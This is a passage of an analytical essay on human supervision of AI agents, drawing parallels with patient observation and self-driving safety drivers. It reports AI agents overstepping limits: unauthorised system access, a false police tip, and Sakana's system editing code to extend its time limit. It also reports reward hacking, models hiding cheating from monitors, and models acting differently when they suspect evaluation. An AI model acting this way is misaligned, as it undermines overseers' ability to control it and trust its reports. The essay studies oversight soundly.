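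Anthropic has also found incidents late. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's model Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given it access to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model did). That search missed a group of transcripts, so the company did not discover the fourth case, from January 2026, until August.

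Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Human review would have taken nearly 80 years of full-time work at just one minute per transcript, so Anthropic had little choice but to use a model, even though this meant relying on Claude to find its own misconduct.

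Outside investigators had the same problem with the Hugging Face breach. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, so it had to leave much of the analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents". Reviewing logs afterwards is therefore less dependable than it sounds, even when investigators know roughly what they are looking for.

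In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases from the company's own tests and everyday use. It sorts them into four kinds, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the tip had been marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

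Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, and a tip in a spam folder probably did little damage. The delay in noticing it is more worrying, because nothing about the tip suggests that Anthropic would have noticed a more damaging action any sooner. The company has since suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations, which should prevent such actions during tests whether or not anyone is watching.

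### How often people approve an agent's requests

Users of Claude Code approve 93% of the agent's requests, according to Anthropic's figures in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. This figure doesn't show whether users read the requests, though people often cite it as evidence that they don't. Most requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful, and the user refuses 70. The approval rate is 93% whether those 70 include all ten harmful requests or none of them.

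Anthropic also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let all of the agent's actions be approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who have used it about ten times.

These figures suggest that some users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That could be an improvement, since a user who interrupts has at least noticed something, though they may only have changed their mind about the task. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasises that experienced users give the agent much more freedom without intervening much more often. Experienced users may also differ from beginners in other ways, as people who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it long before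 their 750th session.

To measure how well people review requests, researchers need to know which requests are harmful. In one controlled study, 1,053 paid developers took part without being told which behaviour was being tested. The software developer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have allowed the unwanted action in 11% of cases. But he thinks it is better than asking people to approve actions constantly, because nobody stays careful when they have to click "OK" every few steps.

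An 11% miss rate might be acceptable for mistakes that are easy to reverse, but not for deleting a company's only copy of its data. The miss rate may also be higher in practice. Willison worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads than about accidents. An attacker can keep adjusting such instructions until some get through, so the success rate against accidents may be a poor predictor of the rate against attacks.

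### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue and automation bias can both lead someone to approve a harmful action. People with approval fatigue stop reading requests closely because they have already approved so many harmless ones. In automation bias, they read the request but accept it because they trust the machine more than their own judgement. Reducing the number of requests should help with fatigue, but it would do less to reduce automation bias.

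In a 2023 experiment on automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Experience gave only partial protection, since the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

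Approval prompts encourage the same mistake, because a request to do something also implies that the agent considers it a good idea. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers took shortcuts when supervising coding agents, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, or assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the bug.

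Even a supervisor who is paying full attention can find a single request difficult to judge. An agent might ask to read a list of customers, then to compress a file, then to upload the file to a storage site. Each step is ordinary, but together they could send private data to a stranger. OpenAI has concluded that checking individual actions is not enough for long tasks, because their purpose becomes clear only from the whole sequence. A user who approved the first step an hour ago may not remember it when the third request arrives.

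Mitchell and colleagues argue that people also get worse at supervising AI the longer they do it. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which observed that people who take over only when a machine fails get little practice at the job, although the failures are often the hardest cases. Budzyń and colleagues reported some evidence of this in medicine in 2025. Doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies done without AI before the clinics introduced it, and in 22% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

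Approvals from tired users could also create a feedback loop. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their agents. If tired users approve whatever looks confident and easy to skim, training will reward agents for confident, simple summaries, which will make problems harder for users to notice. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential risk and have not measured it.

### When asking less often is safer

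If reviewers get tired, an agent that asks permission for everything could be less safe than one that asks only about the riskiest actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this by simulating the review of 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge. A program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a simulated human reviewer.

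The simulated reviewer is perfect at first and then becomes tired. If $C$ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring, the chance that they judge request number $\ell$ correctly is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. The chance of a correct decision then falls to 80% by the 35th request and is 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the threshold to find what share of actions the reviewer should see so that the fewest dangerous ones get through.

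| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, showing the reviewer about two-thirds or three-quarters of the actions was safer than showing all of them. When the reviewer saw fewer, the program automatically let through too many dangerous actions, and when the reviewer saw more, they were too tired for the extra requests to help much.

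This simulation used scored actions and had no human participants. Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a real one could take a break. Of the 125 actions, 83 needed a person's approval or should not have happened at all, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The simulation gives a good reason to test how often agents should ask for approval, but its percentages don't establish the right frequency.

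Turan also examined how much reviewers disagree about what is risky, using language models as the reviewers. One labelled 87 of the actions safe and another only 45. We would expect them to disagree, because Turan had instructed them to be pragmatic or cautious. Human colleagues might disagree less, or about different actions.

Invented numbers can illustrate the basic trade-off. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. A reviewer who reads all 1,000 gets tired and catches 40% of the harmful ones, or 4. Now suppose a filter selects 200 actions, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones. With fewer to read, the reviewer catches 90% of those 8, or about 7. At 30 seconds per action, the review also takes less than two hours instead of more than eight.

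The result depends on how good the filter is and how much reviewers tire. If the filter picked out only 4 of the harmful actions, the reviewer would catch between 3 and 4 of them, slightly fewer than without a filter. If a reviewer could still catch 80% of the harmful actions when reading all 1,000, they would find 8 without the filter, and adding it would make things worse. We would need both numbers to choose the best policy for a real agent, and researchers have hardly begun to measure how much reviewers tire.

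Filtering was also difficult in Turan's test. To catch every dangerous action, the program had to send the reviewer nearly all the safe ones too, and a more capable language model was only slightly better at telling them apart. The actions were unusually hard to classify, so filters may do better on everyday tasks.

### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

Mitchell and colleagues collected possible remedies from research on automation and human attention. They sort them into six groups.

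| Type of remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Making people think before they decide | The reviewer writes down their own view before seeing the agent's |
| Choosing what to ask about | The agent presents a set of related changes together, after software has checked the routine parts |
| Checking the reviewer | The company plants known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them |
| Training | The reviewer regularly does the task without AI |
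| Managing workload | Reviewers take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and work in shifts |
| Designing the role | The reviewer has relevant expertise, no output targets and nothing to gain from approving |

They did not test these remedies on people supervising agents, and call on other researchers to do so. Most of them come from other kinds of work, but a few are their own, such as tracking whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

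Evidence for some of the remedies comes from other settings. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried several ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's advice, such as asking them to decide first. These methods reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest. Companies may therefore be reluctant to adopt them, especially if users can switch to an agent that asks fewer questions.

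Planted errors are particularly useful because they measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, which approval rates don't. Airports similarly project images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. If a reviewer catches 7 of 10 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. But reviewers who see 100 planted errors will also be more alert than reviewers who almost never see one, so the test may overstate how well they do the rest of the time.

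A company could instead track how quickly people approve requests. If reviewers spend less and less time on increasingly complicated requests, they have probably stopped reading them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers can also easily get around it by leaving a request on the screen for a minute before approving it unread.

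Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned when to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, often faster than anyone can follow. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Anthropic's experienced users, who approve less and interrupt more, may already be adapting. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many harmful actions new and experienced users catch.

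Mitchell and colleagues say that better explanations and logs would help, but that people rarely read every detail and an explanation can be wrong. Better tools also cannot give a tired reviewer a break or remove a target that rewards fast approvals.

### The case for requiring human oversight by law

One argument for requiring human oversight is that companies cannot test everything an agent might do before they release it, because agents choose their own steps and nobody can list all the possible sequences. Mitchell and colleagues add that people cannot reliably catch mistakes by checking only the finished work, and conclude that someone has to supervise the agent while it runs.

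A second argument for a law is that companies and users save money by supervising agents less, since monitoring uses computing power and approval prompts slow people down, but the damage may fall on someone else. Neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police, for example, had agreed to take part in the tests that affected them. A law could make companies take account of harm to outsiders, and would prevent a careful company from losing business to a careless one.

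Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of trouble, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it with a button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

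The Act's supervision duties apply only to particular uses of AI, such as recruitment, credit decisions, policing and critical infrastructure, and should be in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system acts. An agent that writes ordinary business software would usually fall outside them. The duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

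American proposals have focused on the power to stop AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced after the Hugging Face breach, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. A rival bill would leave the decision with companies. In September 2026, the governor of California told state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. Stan notes that experts doubt a switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres and a company may not control all of them. Regular checks are still a good idea, since OpenAI did not discover that its automatic stop was broken until it needed it.

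The strongest objection to these laws is that people may be unable to provide the oversight they require. Ben Green, who studies technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't, and that the rules can make matters worse by making a flawed system look safe and letting its makers blame the person meant to oversee it. A user who has approved hundreds of harmless requests and then one harmful one could easily be blamed in this way.

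Others argue that oversight will become unnecessary as companies get better at making AI systems behave as intended, but Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this will happen and that agents make consequential mistakes now. The incidents of 2026 support the second point. They also show why a law needs to require more than a person's presence, since people were present at OpenAI both when the agents used the message board and when the training run failed to stop. Article 14 requires that effective oversight be possible, but sets no minimum for how many harmful actions the overseer must catch. To check whether oversight works in practice, regulators could ask companies to plant known errors, time their emergency stops and report the results.

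## Which findings carry over to AI agents

Nobody appears to have compared the constant observation of patients or prisoners with the supervision of AI agents, so the comparison here is new and untested. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a paper on AI in healthcare, offers the nearest published parallel. Its model is clinical supervision, in which an experienced clinician regularly reviews a therapist's work and looks for gradual drift. This works well for finding problems that build up over many conversations, but the supervisor is not in the room and cannot interrupt.

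Findings about observers should carry over best, because a person watching an agent gets bored and tired just as a nurse does. Findings about whether observation prevents harm carry over least.

### Whom the watching protects

Hospital observation of patients who might be violent is a closer precedent for supervising AI agents than suicide watch is. Suicide watch protects the person being watched, whereas people supervise agents mainly to protect someone else, such as the owner of data that an agent might delete.

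Supervising AI agents to prevent harm to other people is easier to justify than observing suicidal patients, because it doesn't involve overriding someone's wishes for their own good. Much of the case against constant observation concerns whether staff should do that. But researchers know even less about whether observation prevents violence than about whether it prevents self-harm.

Hospitals often assign two observers to a patient who may hurt others. A person supervising an AI agent may also be unable to stop it alone, as OpenAI's staff found in September 2026. The equivalent of a second observer is a second way to halt the agent that works even if the first fails.

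The comparison is weaker on who else can raise the alarm. Someone about to be hit on a ward can often see it coming and call for help, whereas an agent's victims may be strangers in another organisation. Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems three days before OpenAI's monitors raised an alert, but by then the attack had already peaked. The possible harm also differs in scale, because a violent patient can hurt only the people within reach, while copies of one model can make the same mistake in thousands of places.

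### Lapses, handovers and false records

People who supervise agents probably lose attention at least as often as ward staff do. A nurse can talk or play cards with a patient, but someone watching an agent has only a screen of text. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) warns that long periods of monitoring can be monotonous and stressful, and can take experts away from the work they trained for.

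*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) argues that even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes, and that they should review only the cases most likely to need human attention. The 30-minute limit may not apply to every kind of work, since tiredness seemed to matter little in the breast X-ray trial. But rare problems are easy to miss at any time, and most of what agents do is harmless.

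The main reason to expect better results with agents is that software can record everything they do. An agent's supervisor who looks away for a minute can therefore replay that minute, which a nurse cannot do. Software can also filter routine actions out of what the supervisor reviews and pause the agent before a risky action.

Recordings help only if someone can make sense of them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidential birthplaces lie furthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages over this simple question, and the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read.

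Passi and Singh also followed researchers who were testing agents in a biology laboratory. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, but it used a single fly's data for the whole group. By chance, the answer fell within the accepted range, so anyone who checked only the answer would have passed it. The researchers noticed the mistake when they went through the agent's steps, which they could do because they understood the work. Ward observers need the same kind of understanding to interpret a patient's pacing.

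Understaffing should be less dangerous with agents than with patients. A patient is still at risk when nobody is free to watch, but a company can pause an agent, so a shortage of supervisors could delay work without putting anyone at risk. However, managers will be tempted to let the agent continue because it earns nothing while paused, so the pause is a reliable protection only if it happens automatically.

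Pausing the agent also makes handovers easier, because it gives the new supervisor time to catch up. The log contains every action the previous supervisor saw, but not what they thought of those actions. A supervisor who has become suspicious of an agent over three hours still has to tell the next one, just as a nurse has to pass on a patient's worrying remark.

Invented records of checks, which some ward and prison staff made, should become rarer because software can log the time of every action and approval. But the software only records that someone clicked "approve", not whether they read the request. Passi and Singh warn that an agent's own account of its work may also be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

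### Watching 1,000 agents

A hospital needs about 4.5 full-time staff to watch one patient around the clock. At the same ratio, 1,000 agents would need 4,480 people, or 5,600 after allowing for leave, sickness and training. They would cost about £157 million a year at 2013–14 hospital wages, and people who understand software would probably cost more. If supervisors alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, as in Mackworth's experiment, a company would need twice as many.

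Few companies would pay for continuous human supervision of AI agents, and they have cheaper options. They could run agents only during working hours, whereas a patient still needs watching at night. They could also use software to watch all the agents and have people handle the alerts. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, describes monitoring systems that track agents as they work and either halt them or call for a person.

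If each of the 1,000 agents triggers an alert once every 100 hours, ten alerts arrive in an average hour. If reviews average five minutes, those ten take 50 minutes. Because alerts arrive unevenly, they would often have to wait with only one person on duty. In a standard queueing model, where alerts arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, the average wait is 25 minutes with one person and about one minute with two. Covering two posts around the clock takes about nine full-time staff, or 11 allowing for leave, instead of 4,480.

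| Arrangement for 1,000 agents | People on duty | Full-time staff, before leave | Average wait for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person watches each agent | 1,000 | 4,480 | None |
| Two people answer alerts | 2 | 9 | 1 minute |
| One person answers alerts | 1 | 4.5 | 25 minutes |

Most of the alerts in the second arrangement would be false. If a harmful action occurs once in every 10,000 hours of an agent's work, 1,000 agents will produce one every ten hours. The reviewers would see about 100 alerts in that time, so only about 1% of alerts would be real even if the software caught every harmful action. In the luggage experiment, volunteers missed 30% of the tools they were searching for when tools were that rare. The reviewers might do better or worse, so the company would have to measure their performance with planted cases before relying on them.

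Alerts may also arrive together. Patients on a ward rarely all become dangerous at the same moment, but 1,000 copies of a model might all react badly to the same faulty instruction. Two reviewers could then face hundreds of alerts at once. The reviewers could still cope if each agent paused when it triggered an alert, because paused agents could do no further harm.

### Speed and reversibility

We can learn very little about agents from the hospital studies of outcomes. They could not establish whether constant observation prevents self-harm, and even a clear answer might not apply to agents. On a ward, observation may work because a nurse calms the patient, or because the crisis passes before the patient can act on it. An agent with a harmful plan has no crisis that will pass, so delaying it helps only if someone uses the time to correct the plan.

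Agents can also act much faster than people. A nurse within arm's reach of a patient can often intervene within seconds, but OpenAI's central system may take 35 seconds to halt a job. In that time, an agent that deletes 20 files a second would delete 700, even if the supervisor reacted instantly.

On the other hand, many of an agent's mistakes are reversible. A company can restore deleted files from a backup if the agent couldn't reach the backup too, but it can't take back private data that a stranger has already copied.

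Engineers can also slow an agent down where a mistake would be permanent. If every payment is held for ten minutes before it leaves the account, the supervisor has ten minutes to cancel it, however fast the agent works. The delay gives the supervisor some of the advantage a nurse gets from staying close to a patient. But it protects only against dangers someone has anticipated, and an agent may cause harm through an action nobody thought to delay.

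### A randomised trial of supervision

Researchers considered it unethical to withhold constant observation from patients at risk, but they could safely leave AI agents unsupervised in a closed copy of a workplace, where the customers, the money and any damage would be simulated.

Experiments of this general kind are already cheap. For *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) ran 1,260 agents in 420 teams on coding tasks that the agents could not solve honestly. They varied what a scripted teammate said and whether the agents were told that a person would read the team's chat. Running the agents and classifying the results cost $77, about six cents per agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports similar experiments with 84 agents in each condition. Readers checked the flagged work without knowing which condition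 it came from.

Ozer and colleagues' experiment had no human participants, so it can't show how well a person would have stopped the cheating. A trial of supervision could randomly assign each agent run to one of four groups.

| Group | Supervision | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| After the fact | A person reads the log once the run is over | Everything in the simulated workplace |
| One to one | A person watches one agent and can stop it | Everything in the simulated workplace |
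| Alerts | A person answers alerts from 50 agents and can stop any of them | Everything in the simulated workplace |
| Limited access | A person reads the log once the run is over | Only what the task requires |

Researchers would count the harmful actions that took effect in each group. They would also need to record how often supervisors stopped harmless work and how much of their work the agents finished, since a supervisor who stopped everything would prevent all harm. Each supervisor should work shifts under both kinds of live supervision, in random order, so that a few unusually careful people could not determine the result.

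The trial could be far smaller than one on hospital wards. Suppose 20% of runs involve a harmful action without live supervision, and supervision halves that rate. By the formula used for the hospital trial, detecting the difference would take about 200 runs in each group, compared with 82,600 admissions. If each run lasted half an hour, the one-to-one group would need 100 hours of a supervisor's time.

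But the trial is small only because harmful actions are common in it, and people notice common events more easily than rare ones. If only 1% of runs involved a harmful action, each group would need about 4,700 runs, and one-to-one supervision would take 2,350 hours. A sensible compromise would be to run some shifts with many harmful actions and others with few, and measure how quickly supervisors' performance declines as harmful actions become rarer.

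Replaying recorded runs would make the test more precise. Researchers could show the same harmful action to one supervisor after five minutes and to another after two hours, which is impossible with patients. Any difference between large groups of supervisors would then be due to time on the task rather than to the agents. The supervisors would still know they were in a study, so they would probably be more alert than people who do the job every day.

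### How agents behave when watched

Agents sometimes behave differently when told that someone is watching, which could affect both the trial and everyday supervision. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that a notice that a person would review the work cut one model's cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 6.

The effect is not consistent. In an earlier 600-run experiment, reported in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) told some agents that a human auditor would review every change to their files. The notice had only a weak effect on cheating, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. A clear instruction worked much better. The tasks contained tests that contradicted the written specification, and when Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority, no agent cheated in 280 further runs.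 Some apparent misconduct may therefore be a response to confusing instructions, and a supervisor could prevent it more easily by rewriting them than by watching more closely.

Watching can even increase rule-breaking. In the experiment with teams, agents were not supposed to discuss their tasks in the chat. Of those told that a human auditor would read the chat, 6.3% discussed their tasks there, compared with 3.2% of the others. Most of the messages pointed out the faulty test, and some were addressed to the team leader. Perhaps the notice led agents to use the chat to report a problem, which most supervisors would welcome.

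Agents also do not necessarily behave better when they suspect a test. *CheatBench* (2026) found that agents cheated no less in runs where they said they suspected a test of their honesty. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that test awareness can make some models comply more readily with harmful requests, if they infer that the consequences are not real.

Even so, tests may give a misleading picture of what a model will do in ordinary use. IAPS's policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* reports that leading models can distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. The research company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that when models say they are being tested, they appear safer than they are, according to a summary in *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*. Anthropic also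 accepts that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation.

Models' answers don't always show when they suspect a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by looking at the internal activity of six openly available models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of test awareness, and the internal signal poorly predicted which answers did. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model because the model's output mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

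If an AI agent behaves better when observed, that helps its supervisor for as long as the observation continues. But a company that takes the good behaviour as a reason to watch less is making the same mistake as a ward that reduces observation after one quiet day.

### Distrust, paternalism and moral status

Patients may confide less in staff who seem to distrust them, and some prisoners hide suicidal thoughts to avoid the watch cell. Training can also teach an AI model to conceal things, whether or not it has any feelings about being watched. Ozer and Nti cite 2025 research by Baker and colleagues in which models learned to hide cheating from monitors that read their reasoning. If training penalises a model whenever it reveals a problem, the model may learn to stop revealing them. Developers therefore have the same reason as prisons to reduce the penalties for honesty.

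Some models report problems much more readily than others. When a scripted teammate admitted cheating, two Claude models mentioned it in about nine out of ten final reports, according to Ozer and colleagues. The other five models mentioned it in no more than a fifth of theirs, though one of them never read the teammate's message. A nurse may learn over several days that a patient will ask for help, but a supervisor of AI agents would have to test each model and retest it after an update.

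The argument about paternalism mostly does not apply. A patient under constant observation may lose practice at resisting an urge, but a model in ordinary use does not usually change, so watching it should not weaken its restraint. The problem could arise during training if someone always stepped in before the model's mistakes took effect and the model never learned to avoid them. This is speculative, but developers could test it by comparing models trained with and without such interventions.

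Observation could also hurt an agent only if the agent can feel anything or has interests that matter morally. Philosophers disagree about this. Long, Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility of AI systems having moral significance in the near future. Others think consciousness requires a living body, and there is no agreed test to settle the question.

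A change in an agent's behaviour when it is watched doesn't settle whether it minds being watched. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates between agents and found that the agents' vocabulary varied more when they were told that people were monitoring them. An automated monitor had a somewhat smaller effect. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo do not claim that the agents experienced being watched. An ordinary computer program can also run differently in test mode, and people don't take this as a sign that it minds being tested.

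Even if agents can suffer, being watched may not harm them. Patients particularly dislike being watched while they wash or try to sleep, and agents do neither. An agent may also be unable to tell whether anyone is reading its log. Shutting a model down or retraining it against its preferences would raise harder moral questions than watching it does. For now, the possibility that agents have feelings is a weak reason to watch them less, especially when an unsupervised agent might harm people, who can certainly suffer.

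### Limits on access and earned autonomy

Hospitals can make wards safer by removing hazards, and companies can similarly restrict what an agent can access. Passi and Singh describe how users can limit an agent's access to folders and outside services, cap its computing time, and require approval for serious actions. An agent with no access to customer records can't leak them, even when its supervisor isn't watching.

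Restrictions probably carry over to AI agents better than constant observation does, because they do not depend on anyone's attention. But the agent must not be able to change them. When the company Sakana AI tested a system that automates research, the system tried to extend a time limit by editing the code. Engineers can also make mistakes, as when Anthropic's supposedly closed tests turned out to have access to the real internet. Restrictions can also block useful or harmless actions. An agent that can read a company's software but not change it may find a fault and be unable to fix it, just as locked rooms on a ward restrict patients who pose no danger.

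Widening an agent's access after good conduct is the counterpart of step-down. A company might approve every action at first, then watch the agent live, and eventually only read its logs. Experienced users of Claude Code already do something like this informally by approving fewer actions individually, but they may be responding more to familiarity than to a careful assessment of risk.

Statistics can show how much good conduct is enough. If an agent completes $n$ independent tasks without a harmful action, the highest harm rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with its record satisfies

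$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 tasks without harm, the agent could still be causing harm in as many as 1 task in 100. To be confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 tasks without harm. No patient could provide this much evidence before leaving the ward, but 1,000 agents each doing ten tasks a day would provide it in three days.

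The calculation assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. A new version of the model is like a new patient, and an agent with new tools is like a patient who has moved to a ward with different hazards. In both cases the company should reassess the risk, as Archibald advised hospitals to do after every move. The company also needs evidence that the agent behaves just as well when it does not expect anyone to check. It can get this evidence by telling every agent the same thing about supervision and then reviewing a random sample of logs.

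Hospitals let one member of staff start or increase observation but require a joint decision to reduce it. This rule is also worth copying for AI agents. Anyone supervising an agent could stop it, but at least two people would have to agree to give it more freedom. Companies may find this slow, but giving an agent too much freedom can do much more harm than an unnecessary pause, which loses some working time.

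### Blame and the safety driver

A supervisor can be held responsible for harm they had little chance of preventing. Passi and Singh warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", named after the parts of a car that absorb the force of a crash. The company that builds an agent decides how fast it works and what it shows the user, but the user who approved the harmful step may take the blame. Nurses worry about similar blame at inquests, and some continue observation for too long as a result. The user of an agent has little reason to be so cautious on an ordinary day, when refusing requests only slows down their own work.

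The law may not resolve this soon. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the European Union's rules on human oversight are poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people. It also reports that the EU has approved a delay to its rules for high-risk AI.

Self-driving cars show how blame can fall on a supervisor, and they are also an alternative to hospital wards as a precedent for supervising AI agents. Companies testing these cars have long employed safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel and take over if the car makes a mistake. In some ways their job is closer to supervising an agent than nursing is, because they watch a machine that nearly always works.

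On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* summarises the investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software never recognised her as a pedestrian and relied on the safety driver to prevent a collision. The driver was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

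The NTSB's full report estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The driver's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the driver had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. The car had been on public roads for only 39 minutes, so a long shift does not explain the inattention. The investigators blamed automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a machine because it rarely fails. The driver had already completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

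Uber had enough staff in Tempe, with 254 operators for 40 cars, or more than six per car. But a few months earlier it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely watched the video from the driver-facing cameras. Even so, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018. Regular checks might well have found more.

Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking, because it could interfere with Uber's own system. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 versions of the crash with this braking switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results may be too optimistic, because the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the built-in braking did not depend on anyone watching the road. After the crash, Uber kept it on during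 tests.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had broken an important rule and was partly to blame. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and failing to guard against complacency, and punishing the driver did nothing to correct either problem.

Tempe was a single crash, and we don't know how many collisions attentive safety drivers prevented, just as we don't know how many deaths constant observation prevented. Driving is also harder to supervise than many kinds of office work, because a safety driver can't pause a car at 40 mph to think about what to do. An AI agent's supervisor may have as long as they need if the agent waits for them.

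Some companies, such as Waymo in several American cities, now carry passengers without a safety driver. Remote staff can give a car guidance in confusing situations, but they don't watch the road continuously or stand ready to brake. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying the public, so a company needs approval for each step. Regulators can judge self-driving cars partly by their crashes per mile. AI agents do much more varied work, and many of their mistakes go unnoticed, so a clean record is weaker evidence that an agent is ready to work unsupervised.
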